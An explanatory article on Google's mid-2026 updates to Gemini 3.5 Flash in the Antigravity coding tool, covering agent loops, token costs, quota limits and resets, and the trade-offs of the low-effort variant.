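# Google's June 2026 update to Gemini 3.5 Flash in Antigravity

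## Gemini 3.5 Flash, Antigravity and what a model update changes

In early June 2026, Google released a new version of its Gemini 3.5 Flash model in Antigravity, its coding tool, after users complained about the quality of the model's work. The new version kept the old name. Android Authority's *Google resets Gemini rate limits alongside new Gemini 3.5 Flash model deployment* reported that Google also reset the usage counters of free and paid users.

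Gemini is Google's family of large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that hold what it has learned. Antigravity adds software that lets the model open files, edit code and run programs for a user. A complaint that "the model got worse" can therefore refer to several different things, which are easiest to separate by following one piece of work through the system.

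### One small task, step by step

Suppose that a developer runs a web shop whose invoices print dates in the wrong order, and types: "Invoices show the month before the day. Fix it and run the tests." (Tests, in this sense, are short programs that check whether the code still behaves as it should.)

Software first splits this request into tokens, pieces of text that range from a single character to a whole word. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a token in Gemini models is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words, so the request is about 20 tokens long. The model also writes its answer token by token, and Google charges for both input and output. The answer can be far longer than the question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, his 11-token prompt produced 14,403 tokens of output and cost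 just under 13 cents (*Gemini 3.5 Flash*, 2026).

Before it answers, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, which also use tokens. On the invoice task, it might work out that the shop formats all its dates in one shared function, and that changing it would also alter the shipping labels. How much the model reasons depends partly on the effort level, which can be set to Low, Medium or High in Antigravity. According to Google's developer guide, *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, higher levels also encourage the model to use more tools to explore and verify. At a low level, then, an agent might correct the first date format it finds and stop, while at a high level it might look for others and check the result.

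So far the model has only produced text, which cannot repair invoices by itself. The agent loop turns that text into actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex, OpenAI's rival coding agent. On each pass, the model either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that displays a file. The model cannot run the command itself, so the software around it, called the harness, does. The harness then adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model for the next pass.

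For the invoices, the harness first sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the developer's request. The model outputs a call to search the code, and the harness returns three places that format dates. The model then outputs calls to change a line in one of them and run the tests. One test fails because the change also affected the shipping labels. After a second edit the tests pass, and the model writes that the dates are now in the right order. That message ends the loop, and it would have done so even if the model had skipped the tests.

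The loop also explains why agents use so many tokens. Every pass sends the whole history again, so the total grows much faster than the number of steps. If the first call carries 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, then *n* calls use a total of 10,000*n* + 1,000*n*(*n* − 1) input tokens. That makes 580,000 tokens for 20 calls and 1.96 million for 40, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the input. With caching, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the text and charge less for it.

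Google's *Antigravity Agent* documents a version of the agent that developers can call from their own programs and that uses the same harness as Antigravity. Google estimates that a data-analysis task there uses 300,000 to 3 million input tokens and 30,000 to 150,000 output tokens, and that complex jobs can reach 3 to 5 million tokens in a single request. Typically, 50–70% of the input comes from the cache. An agent that repeatedly reads the same files can therefore use up a user's allowance even if it writes hardly any code.

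The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account in a single call. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it is 1,048,576 tokens. When a session grows long, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a shorter summary. According to Google's documentation, its callable agent does this at about 135,000 tokens, roughly 13% of the window. The threshold may be higher in Antigravity itself. One user in the forum thread *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution* checked the logs of past sessions and found 220,000 to 260,000 tokens between compactions, but those sessions used a later model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the counts are estimates based on four characters per token.

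The user who opened that thread complained that compaction wiped out detailed plans just as the agent was about to carry them out. In the web shop, the summary might omit an early instruction to leave the archived invoices alone, and the agent would then change them even though the model itself had not got worse. But keeping more text in the window can also make details harder to find. On MRCR v2, a test of finding particular items in long texts, the launch version of Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 77.3% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but scored 26.6% at a million, according to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026).

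### The model that Google launched in May

Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference. It built the model on Gemini 3 Flash and presented it as its strongest yet for coding and agentic work. Flash had been Google's faster, cheaper line, below the larger Pro models, but the launch announcement, *Gemini 3.5*, stressed that the new Flash model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on difficult coding and agent benchmarks.

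The model card supports this, though the margins vary widely. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 76.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, a varied set of programming tasks, Flash scored 55.1% and Pro 54.2%. Flash scored lower than Pro on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, with 72.1% against 77.1%.

A score of this kind depends on both the model and the harness. According to Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026), the Terminal-Bench figure comes from Terminus 2, that benchmark's default harness, while for SWE-Bench Pro Google used an internal version of the Antigravity harness and averaged five runs. The SWE-Bench Pro result is therefore closer to what Antigravity users had. Its lead is less than a point, small enough that another harness might have reversed it.

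People who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them were less impressed, at least with its code. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that as of 24 May the model ranked ninth for text overall, first in mathematics and 31st in coding on the Arena.ai leaderboards.

Price matters more to the rest of the story than these rankings. Google charged developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $9 per million output tokens, three times the price of Gemini 3 Flash and three quarters of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $1,551.60 running its benchmarks on Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort and $892.28 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Willison noted on launch day. Since 3.5 Flash cost a quarter less per token but its bill was 1.7 times as large, it must have used roughly 2.3 times as many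 tokens. High effort is not the default, but such heavy token use was still bound to be a problem on plans that limit use over five hours and over a week.

All of these results describe the 19 May version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index still listed that date as the Gemini 3.5 Flash card's last update after the company had added cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash in July and 3.7 Flash in August, so the card has no scores for the versions released in June. Newer models have since surpassed the launch scores. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists scores of 90.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 61.6% on SWE-Bench Pro for that model, which Google released in September.

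### Antigravity and the people behind it

In November 2025, Google introduced Antigravity, a tool in which agents plan, carry out and verify programming tasks across a code editor, a command line and a web browser (Google, 2025). The first release also offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so users could compare them with Gemini. The agents produce what Google calls Artifacts (task lists, plans, screenshots and recordings), which let users judge the work at a glance, and Google did not expect them to read every command an agent had run. This saves a lot of reading, but it depends heavily on the agent's account of its own work being true.

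Google released Antigravity 2.0 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same day. Antigravity 2.0 is a separate desktop application in which a user can direct several agents at once, and those agents can start others to do parts of a job. Google also released a command-line version and a kit for building custom agents. *Building the agentic future* (Google, 2026) says that the company optimised the harness jointly with its Gemini models, especially Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers who opened Antigravity that week were therefore using both a new model and a new harness, so any change they noticed could have come from either.

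Varun Mohan, a director at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who works on Antigravity, announced the June version on X. Google has continued to use short posts there, often to tell users about changes to the tool. In a post on 5 December 2026, Mohan said Antigravity had 5 million weekly users, Faisal (2026) reported in *Google's Antigravity Hits 5 Million Weekly Users as Gemini Quota Resets*. By then the May model was long out of date. On 1 December, Google had removed even Gemini 3.8 Flash from Antigravity's menu to concentrate on models such as Gemini 4 Neon, according to EconoTimes' *Antigravity Quotas Reset as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon Exit* (2026).

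### Where quality can change

People usually take a model update to mean a change to the weights. Google trains the model further, and the model then makes different decisions when given the same request in the same harness. For example, the agent on the invoice task might start looking for the shipping labels before it edits anything, or stop doing so.

A serving system on Google's computers runs the weights to produce answers. It has its own settings, such as those for how it picks each next token from the candidates the model has scored. Google strongly advises developers to leave these at their defaults, because it has optimised the reasoning of its Gemini 3 models for them. A bad setting or a fault in the serving system can spoil the output even when the weights are sound. A new model version may contain new weights, new serving settings or both, and readers cannot tell which from the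 term "new version" alone. Nor can they tell from "export", the word Nokiapoweruser used for a further version of Gemini 3.5 Flash that Google released to stop the model repeating text.

The effort level is a third thing to check. At launch, Google had already lowered the default for developers from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium in Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone who switched models without changing the settings also got a lower effort level, and might have blamed the new model for the effects of that lower setting.

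The harness can raise costs or lower quality even if the model doesn't change. Bolin gives an example from Codex, where an early version of the support for outside tools listed them in an inconsistent order. Caching works only if the beginning of the text stays identical, so the provider had to recompute what it could have reused. Changes to the standing instructions or to when compaction happens also affect the user without any change to the model.

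The quota, the amount of use that a plan allows, does not change the model's answers, but it determines whether a developer can ask for a second attempt when the first one fails or has to stop with the labels half repaired. Someone whose quota has just been reset may well judge the tool more kindly for a few days. In June the new version and the reset arrived together, so crediting the model with an improvement would have required running the same tasks on the old and new versions, in the same harness and at the same effort level.

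The name in the menu doesn't show whether the model has changed. Google's naming rules for developers who call its models from their own programs give gemini-3.5-flash as an example of a stable name and say that "Stable models usually don't change." Google points names that end in "latest" to each new release and promises two weeks' notice by email. Tech Dev Notes' *pages/changelog.txt* (2026), a copy of Google's release notes for developers up to 24 June, lists the launch of Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May and a new feature on 24 June that lets the model operate a computer, but no new version in between. Either both the developers' model and the one in Antigravity changed and Google made no entry, or only the one in Antigravity changed, in which case a programmer who used both that month was working with two different models under the same name.

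## The May 2026 quota limits and the resets that followed

Paying users began to complain about quotas the day after Gemini 3.5 Flash came out. Google had just changed how it measured use, and a handful of prompts could use up an allowance. Within three days it raised the limits in Antigravity twice. It also reset usage counters each time, and continued to reset them for the rest of the year.

### From counting prompts to metering work

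Until May 2026, the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, limited how many prompts a user could send each day. At I/O, Google announced in *Everything new in our Google AI subscriptions* (2026) that it would limit computation instead. How much of the allowance a prompt uses now depends on its complexity, the features it uses and the length of the chat. The allowance refills every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit.

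Google argued, correctly, that a simple text prompt takes far less computation than a video or a complex coding request. A limit on the number of prompts therefore favours people who send the most demanding ones. But subscribers who could once count their remaining prompts now had to guess how much of their allowance the next one would use. Google's help page (2026) gives only a rough guide: making images, videos or music, and using the larger Pro model or extended thinking, all use up the allowance faster.

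Antigravity had worked roughly this way since December 2025, when Google (2025) told users that consumption depended on the "work done" by the agent. Quotas on paid plans already refilled every five hours, and those on the free plan every week. In March, PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that Pro subscribers suddenly faced waits of nearly a week because their five-hour refills now stopped once they reached a weekly limit. The more expensive Ultra plan had no weekly cap at the time, but it had one by 30 October, according to Agentpedia's guide *Antigravity Quota*, which used Google's documentation as of that date.

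The weekly limit takes precedence over the five-hour limit. If the weekly limit equaled five full five-hour allowances, a developer who used up one on Monday morning could continue in the afternoon, but after using up the fifth would have to wait until the new week began. The timer in Antigravity would then show days instead of hours. Antigravity meters Gemini models separately from Anthropic and OpenAI models, so a developer who has used up the quota for one group can still switch to the other.

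In May, Google also said for the first time how the plans compare. The prices and multiples below come from 9to5Google's *Gemini's new usage limits are live, and users already seem frustrated* (2026), and the last column divides the limit by the price.

| Plan | Monthly price | Limit in the Gemini app (free plan = 1) | Limit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | – |
| AI Plus | $7.99 | 2 | 0.25 |
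| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | 0.20 |
| AI Ultra (5x) | $100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| AI Ultra (20x) | $200 | 80 | 0.40 |

Some Pro subscribers were annoyed that the cheaper Plus plan offered more quota per dollar. The larger problem was that Google gave no figure for the free plan, so nobody could work out how much quota the other plans included. Subscribers also objected that Google's email compared Pro with the free plan rather than with what Pro had offered a week earlier.

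In the same email, which a user posted in the forum thread *Usage limits in gemini ai pro* (2026), Google extended the new system to Antigravity and ended the 1,000 monthly AI credits included with Pro. Credits let subscribers continue after their quota runs out. At the price users reported in March, about a cent each, 1,000 credits were worth around $10, half the price of the plan. Google wrote that the new limits should still let subscribers "maintain the same experience."

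### Eight minutes of work

On 20 May, PiunikaWeb reported that a handful of prompts or a few videos could lock paying customers out for up to five hours. 9to5Google reported that a single prompt to Gemini 3.5 Flash could use a few per cent of a five-hour allowance, and that early data suggested the model was much more demanding than the previous Flash.

The most detailed record is Vermeulen's *My AI Agent Hit Google's Quota Wall in 8 Minutes*. Vermeulen runs a contest in which seven coding agents each have $100 and twelve weeks to build a start-up without human programming. On 20 May, the Gemini agent switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash in the command-line version of Antigravity. It ran on the $20 Pro plan.

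In its first session the agent repaired 32 broken files and hit the five-hour limit after 8 minutes. The next session lasted 15 minutes. Together they used 40% of the weekly quota. Vermeulen projected about 68 minutes of work a week from this, but the logged 23 minutes for 40% of the quota works out to about 58. In the same contest, Anthropic's Claude ran for about 7 hours a week and OpenAI's Codex for about 21, both on $20 plans.

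Minutes are a poor measure of what a plan is worth, though, because a faster model uses more tokens per minute and so empties a quota sooner for the same work. The older Gemini models had run for about 28 hours a week and spent much of that time stuck on the same bugs, and in Vermeulen's judgement the new model achieved more in 23 minutes than they had in weeks. The log also covers only one unattended agent on one project, and Vermeulen wrote it up for a writing contest about Google I/O. It shows that such an agent could exhaust a Pro plan very quickly, but not how long the plan lasted for a typical subscriber.

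### Why agents use so much

A person who codes with a model stops to read, think and test by hand, which uses no quota. Vermeulen points out that an unattended agent uses quota for every file it inspects, every failed test and every retry.

The harness also resends the whole history on every turn, as it did for the invoices. If each turn adds *k* tokens, then *n* turns, leaving out the standing instructions, read

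*k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. For a task of 20 turns that is 210 × *k*, and for one of 49 turns it is 1,225 × *k*. The longer task has about two and a half times as many turns but reads nearly six times as many tokens. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the totals are 420,000 and 2.45 million, which would cost $0.63 and $3.68 at Google's list price for input.

This is why a model that checks its work more thoroughly can use so much quota. It is also why a lower effort level, like that of the variant Google added on 25 May, can save more quota than the reduction in turns suggests.

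Caching greatly reduces the computation needed for the repeated reading. If the cache works perfectly, only the *k* new tokens on each turn need fresh computation. Suppose, for illustration, that a cached token counts as a tenth of a new one. The 49-turn task is then equivalent to about 167 × *k* new tokens, down from 1,225 × *k*, and the 20-turn task to 39 × *k*, down from 210 × *k*. The longer task's total is still more than four times the shorter one's.

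In practice, caching doesn't cover every token. *Agentic coding limits*, a cost calculator that draws on Google's documentation, puts the cost of a complex job of 3 to 5 million tokens at up to about $5. Five million input tokens would cost $7.50 at the list price, and caching would explain the difference. At $5, one job costs a quarter of a Pro subscriber's monthly payment. Google's own computing cost is not the same as the list price, but a plan that allowed several of these jobs a day would probably lose money.

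Google has not published a formula for the quota, including how it counts cached tokens. Vermeulen's log contains a hint that rereading the project affects how quickly the quota runs out. The 15-minute session continued from the earlier one, so it did not have to load the project again, and it lasted almost twice as long on what should have been the same allowance. But the two sessions involved different work, so the saved reading may account for only part of the difference.

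### Two increases and the "9x" figure

At 05:25 UTC on 21 May, about 36 hours after the launch, Varun Mohan announced that Google was tripling the rate limits for Gemini models on all paid Antigravity plans and resetting everyone's quota for the week. The increase was permanent, according to a follow-up post. Less than a day later, Mohan (2026) wrote that people still feared hitting the weekly limit after a couple of sessions, so Google was tripling the weekly quotas "AGAIN" on all paid plans and resetting them once more.

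Android Authority's *Google gives Antigravity users another major Gemini quota boost* (2026) and Rocky's *Big giveaway! Google twice tripled Antigravity's weekly Gemini model usage quota* (2026) both reported a ninefold increase after two triplings. That figure is correct at most for the weekly limit. Google's developer account (2026) put asterisks around the word "Weekly" when it announced the 22 May increase, which left the five-hour limit at three times its original size.

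Even for the weekly limit, the figure is correct only if the 21 May increase had already tripled that limit. Mohan's "AGAIN" implies that it had. But Kilpatrick (2026), also of Google, wrote that the company had tripled the limits again, "but this time, the weekly quotas", which could mean that the 21 May increase applied only to the five-hour limit. In that case, the weekly limit rose threefold in total.

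Vermeulen's log supports the ninefold reading. After the 21 May increase, the agent ran for about 50 minutes on a five-hour allowance, and Vermeulen projected more than five hours of running time a week. If the weekly limit had still been worth about 58 minutes, a single five-hour allowance would have used up nearly all of it.

The 22 May increase let agents work longer before they reached the weekly limit. In the log, two full five-hour allowances used 40% of the original weekly limit, so a week contained five. An agent that used up each allowance as soon as it refilled would have been locked out within a day. Tripling both limits let it do more in each session, but the week still contained five allowances. Tripling the weekly limit again raised that to fifteen, so the same agent could have kept going for about three days.

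Vermeulen put the improvement from the 21 May increase alone at four to five times, while Google had promised three. The difference probably came from the reset, which happened during one of the measured sessions and erased the record of quota already used in it. Vermeulen mentions both the reset and a different mix of prompts as possible reasons, and warns against treating the figure as general.

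Neither increase applied to free users or to the Gemini app, where Google made smaller changes the following week. *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (Li, 2026) reports that Google capped how much quota a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, stopped counting prompts to its lightest model toward the quota, and said that failed requests would not count either. The cap addressed the most alarming complaint, that one prompt with large files could use much of an allowance.

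The limits ended up at nine times those Google had introduced that same week. Android Authority noted that several users thought they still had less than before the change. This is quite possible, since nine times 58 minutes is less than nine hours a week, and Vermeulen's agent used to run for 28 hours. It used older and presumably cheaper models then, so the comparison is a better measure of how long an agent could run than of how much computation Google was providing.

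### What a reset is worth

Google soon reset the quotas again. On 23 May, PiunikaWeb reported a reset for all users, along with an apology and fixes to Antigravity 2.0. Google reset them again on 25 May, in early June with the new model version, and in mid-June. People can easily mistake these resets for higher limits.

If a plan has a weekly limit of 100 units, a reset gives 90 units back to a developer who has used 90, 40 to one who has used 40, and none to one who has used none. Getting 90 units back helps a lot if the developer would otherwise have waited six days for the quota to refill, but very little if it was about to refill anyway. The weekly limit stays at 100 units after the reset.

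Tripling the limit gives each of the three developers another 200 units a week while the increase lasts. The developer on holiday also benefits after returning to work.

Google can also make each task use fewer units, for example through better caching or a model that needs fewer turns. If a task that used 10 units now uses 5, the same weekly limit of 100 units covers twenty tasks instead of ten. Subscribers can also get less work done without any change in the stated limit if Google replaces an efficient model with a heavier one or counts more units for the same tokens.

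A reset suits a company that has annoyed its heaviest users, because they are the most likely to have hit the limit and so gain the most from it. It is also a one-time expense for Google.

### The December resets and the missing 40%

Google reset the quotas on 1 December 2026 and again on 5 December, the second time to celebrate Antigravity reaching 5 million weekly users. Faisal counts the 5 December reset as the 19th since May. If the count starts with the 21 May reset, the average gap was eleven days, but Faisal puts the typical gap at about six, so the resets must have come in clusters with longer breaks between them. Google has never committed to a schedule, so developers who run out of quota can't tell when the next reset will come.

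The 1 December reset applied to all users, regardless of how much quota they had left. EconoTimes noted that Google did not say how large the refreshed allowance was. Within days, subscribers to Ultra, the most expensive plan, said their allowance had shrunk.

The main evidence comes from one user, who tracked consumption before and after the reset in units based on the relative weights of Google's models for developers. *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reports that, by this user's figures, the weekly allowance of the 20x plan fell roughly 40%, from about 2,200 units before 1 December to nearly 1,300 afterwards. The figure for the 5x plan was 325 units, a quarter of 1,300 as expected, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

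TechRadar's *'It is unacceptable'*, which broke the story, presented the cut to weekly limits as fact. *Google AI Ultra Users Report a 40% Cut to Weekly Limits* (Faisal, 2026) was more careful and noted that the 40% figure came from users' measurements, although similar reports appeared in several forum threads.

Google may have cut the limit, but it also made other changes at almost the same time. An introductory discount on Gemini 4 Carbon, one of its heaviest models, ended on 30 November. If the discount had applied to quotas and was around 40%, its end alone would have produced the same measurement without a cut, because each unit of use at standard weights would have taken more of the allowance. Google also removed two lighter models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, from Antigravity on 1 December. Users whom Faisal cites say Carbon uses about six times as much per step as Gemini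 4 Hydrogen. Switching to heavier models would use up a quota sooner, but it should not change a measurement that already accounts for each model's weight.

Subscribers also said that Google's background safety checks now counted against their quota, and that the five-hour limit no longer stopped them from using too much of their weekly quota on one task. McNeal reports that the limit had previously kept a single task from using 20% to 30% of the weekly quota. Removing it would let people work longer without a break, but would also let a runaway agent use up far more of the weekly quota. Faisal, however, describes screenshots of five-hour limits running out in as little as nine minutes, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that the limit no longer worked. Perhaps the change had not reached everyone, or the meter still appeared after it had stopped blocking requests.

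TechRadar asked Google what had changed on 1 December, how the five-hour limit now worked and whether safety checks were supposed to count toward it. Google had not replied when the article came out. The reset on 5 December restored the quota subscribers had used since the start of the month, but Google announced no change to the limit.

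## The low-effort variant of 25 May

On 25 May 2026, Google added a low-effort variant of Gemini 3.5 Flash to Antigravity, six days after the model's launch. Google intended Gemini 3.5 Flash (Low) for simple tasks, which users complained were using up their quotas. Mohan wrote that in internal tests Low generated around 45% fewer tokens than Gemini 3.5 Flash (Medium) and generally outperformed Gemini 3 Flash (High) on software engineering tasks. Mohan did not name the tests or give success rates.

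Because Gemini 3 Flash is the older model, the comparison showed that Low was usually better than the Flash developers had used until May, but not how much worse it was than Medium. The Mainstream's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Low to reduce token usage on Antigravity* overlooked the difference between the two models. It introduced a High variant of Gemini 3.5 Flash and then reported that Low outperformed it, which would mean that the same model writes better code when it reasons less.

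Google reset quotas the same day. Mohan's post mentions only paid plans, while Android Authority's *Google's latest attempt to fix token quotas is here* and The Mainstream both say the reset also covered free plans. The post is better evidence of what Google had decided, though Google may have extended the reset to free plans later.

One user asked whether Google had tested the model before launch. According to Android Authority, Mohan replied that staff had used it for a while, but that Google had focused on complex tasks and had not properly measured token use on simpler ones. Mohan also said that Low changed only the effort level, not the standing instructions or compaction. Higher levels are better suited to complex tasks.

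### What an effort level changes

Google offers developers four levels for this model. It recommends minimal for quick answers and simple tool calls, low for coding and agent tasks that need fewer steps, medium for complex code, and high for the most difficult problems.

The effort level affects how long the model reasons, how many tools it calls and how much it checks its work. On the invoice task, an agent at high effort might also compare two ways of changing the date format, and print a sample invoice after the tests pass. Each extra action requires another call to the model, which sends the whole history again.

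Sun, Kwon and colleagues measured these effects in eight models, none of them Gemini, in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). They varied the effort level while keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. To compare costs fairly, they looked only at tasks that a model had solved at every level. On such tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at extra-high, and the mean cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Input tokens accounted for $0.43 of that increase. On Terminal-Bench tasks that it passed at both levels, Claude Sonnet 5 made nearly twice as many checks at the higher level (12.3 against 6.6).

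However, less reasoning doesn't always save money. GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls with reasoning turned off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.58 times as much, presumably because it used trial and error to find what it could have worked out with a little reasoning.

Companies build effort levels in different ways. Sun and colleagues note that OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. Google's guides explain when to use each level but not how the levels work internally, so "low" in Gemini may have little in common with "low" in other companies' models.

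On 25 May, Antigravity added a menu entry for a setting that Google already offered elsewhere. Developers could select all four levels through Google's API, which lets their own programs call the model, and Google's guide advertised an improved low level for code. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists the same four levels for business customers. Android Authority was therefore wrong when it wrote in June that the levels were specific to Antigravity, a claim that Ubergizmo (2026) attributed to Google.

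Android Authority thought Medium in Antigravity was the original 3.5 Flash under a new name, which fits the change in the API's default from high in Gemini 3 Flash to medium. A developer who used Gemini 3 Flash (High) until 19 May and chose Low on 25 May would have gone down two levels, though on a newer model.

### When a cheaper attempt saves tokens

An attempt that uses fewer tokens is no bargain if it fails too often. Suppose that each attempt uses *T* tokens and succeeds with probability *p*, that attempts are independent, and that the developer retries until one works. The average number of attempts is then 1/*p*, and the expected number of tokens per solved task is

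*T* / *p*.

Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, use the same ratio with dollars in place of tokens.

If Medium uses *T* tokens per attempt, Low uses 0.55*T*. Low uses fewer tokens per solved task when 0.55*T*/*p*(Low) is less than *T*/*p*(Medium), so *p*(Low) must be more than 55% of *p*(Medium). In the table, Medium uses 100 tokens per attempt and the success rates are invented. The last column shows the result of trying Low once and switching to Medium after a failure.

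| Success rates | Low until solved | Medium until solved | Low once, then Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low 0.6, Medium 0.8 | 92 | 125 | 105 |
| Low 0.2, Medium 0.5 | 275 | 200 | 215 |

On the easier task, in the first row, Low succeeds 75% as often as Medium and saves about a quarter of the tokens. On the harder task, in the second row, it succeeds only 40% as often, and a developer who sticks with it uses 38% more tokens than with Medium. Trying Low just once risks far fewer tokens, using 15 extra on the harder task and saving 20 on the easier one. Either approach saves tokens if Low's success rate is above 55% of Medium's.

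Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the request about the invoices will probably misread it again, and if Low can't do a task at all, retrying won't help. The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure without any extra work. If the tests miss the broken shipping labels, the developer will have to deal with them later, and the token count doesn't include that work.

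Using an average success rate can also understate the tokens needed. Suppose that Low succeeds nine times in ten on half of a developer's tasks and one time in ten on the rest. Its average success rate is 0.5, which would give 110 tokens per solved task. But the easy tasks take an average of 61 tokens each and the hard ones 550, so retrying until every task is solved takes an average of 306 tokens per task.

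Mohan's 45% figure also covers only generated tokens, while most of the tokens in agent work are input. At Google's list prices, with the 90% discount for cached input, a job with a million input tokens, 60% of them cached, and 100,000 output tokens would cost $0.69 for input and $0.90 for output. If Low generated 45% fewer tokens but made the same calls, the total would fall from $1.59 to about $1.19, a saving of about 25%. If it also made fewer calls, the saving could be much larger.

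Output token counts can miss much of the cost of running a model, as was already clear with Gemini 3.5 Flash. At high effort, it generated about as many output tokens on Artificial Analysis' benchmarks as Gemini 3 Flash had (73 million against 72 million), but it cost 5.5 times as much to run. The threefold price rise explains part of the increase, and most of the rest came from extra input tokens, because the new model took more turns.

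### Measurements of Gemini at different levels

The day after the launch, Batra ran a few small tasks at each level through the API (*Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini Omni*, 2026). The table gives the reasoning tokens for a short arithmetic puzzle and two Python functions, one that reads a grid of numbers in a spiral and one that checks whether a string can be split into given words.

| Task | Low | Medium | High |
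|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzle | 245 | 302 | 387 |
| Spiral function | 408 | 1,241 | 2,192 |
| Word-splitting function | 298 | 1,619 | 1,050 |

On these easy tasks, Low used 19% fewer reasoning tokens than Medium for the puzzle, 67% fewer for the spiral and 82% fewer for the word-splitting function. Low got everything right. The only error was at Medium, which failed one of five tests for the word-splitting function, but with a single run per level this could easily be chance. In another easy task, looking up salaries with two tools, the model made the same six calls at Low and Medium.

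The saving also varies in later Flash models. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of questions about diagrams, found that Gemini 3.8 Flash used about one third to two thirds fewer tokens at low effort than at medium, depending on the type of question. Google's 45% is therefore plausible as an average, but it doesn't reliably predict the saving on a particular task.

There is no good independent figure for Low on harder work. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash vs Qwen3.5 122B A10B* gives the model 52 points at high, 47 at medium and 36 at minimal on an index of nine evaluations, but omits low. If Low falls between Minimal and Medium, it scores at least 77% of what Medium does, well above the 55% threshold. However, the index isn't a plain success rate, and it mixes easy tasks with hard ones.

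In the forum thread *Gemini 3.5 Flash Low thinking option*, a user who wanted the setting in Antigravity cited a more favourable benchmark result shared by Kilpatrick. Low came within a percentage point of rival flagship models and cost $0.65 per task, against $6.31. The user did not name the benchmark, so it's hard to tell whether its tasks resembled a long coding session.

### Whether more reasoning gives better results

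Low effort can fail badly on demanding work. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on building 47 computer games at three effort levels in the same harness. The model completed 7 games at low effort, with an average of 37,699 reasoning tokens per task, 19 at high effort (138,232 tokens) and 18 at maximum effort (189,210 tokens).

Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 253,000 reasoning tokens per finished game at low, 342,000 at high and 494,000 at maximum. Low has the lowest figure even though it left 40 of the 47 games unfinished. A developer who needs one of those 40 would accept the extra tokens of high effort, because retrying at low might never produce the game.

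In other tests, low effort saved few or no tokens. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) counted the tokens an agent generated per solved task, including those from failed attempts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this number hardly changed with the effort level. In one condition, Claude Sonnet 5 needed 13,274 tokens at low effort, more than at medium (9,741) or high (11,652).

In coding, too, the saving from low effort depends on the job. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software projects, and it earned full marks every time. Low effort cost 46% less than medium on the core of a business management system ($1.00 against $1.85), but 14% less on a technical drawing program ($6.95 against $8.09). On the drawing program, high effort was also cheaper than medium because it took fewer turns.

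The saving also depends on the harness. Weinberger and Hozez tested software that adjusts effort during a task, using Claude Sonnet 5 on the same five tasks in two harnesses. The software cut the cost by about 19% in Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek's harness, where heavy reasoning was the default. A saving measured in Antigravity may therefore not apply to programs that call the same model directly.

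More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) repeatedly prompted a model to keep thinking. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average reasoning length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. Forcing a model to continue is cruder than training it to work at several reasoning levels, so these results are weak evidence of which level is best for Gemini.

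Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this in agents. When they raised GPT-5.6-sol's effort from high to extra-high on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89. They ran each task only once per level, and when they repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce. The extra effort may therefore have been wasted rather than harmful.

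They also tested starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a reliable check finds a failure, much like the strategy in the last column of the earlier table. For GPT-5.6-sol on Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4% compared with always using the highest effort. Part of the gain comes from having a second attempt, and a reliable check is often hard to get in everyday coding. Still, this seems a better use of a Low setting than choosing it for every task in advance.

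### Reports that Low failed on harder tasks

Android Authority wrote in its June article on the new model version that developers had noticed a significant drop in Low's output quality and structural consistency on tasks that needed a little more work, but it did not name or link to any of these developers. Ubergizmo repeated the claim, also without a source, describing a "sharp decline" on more complex analytical tasks. The two articles therefore amount to one unsupported report.

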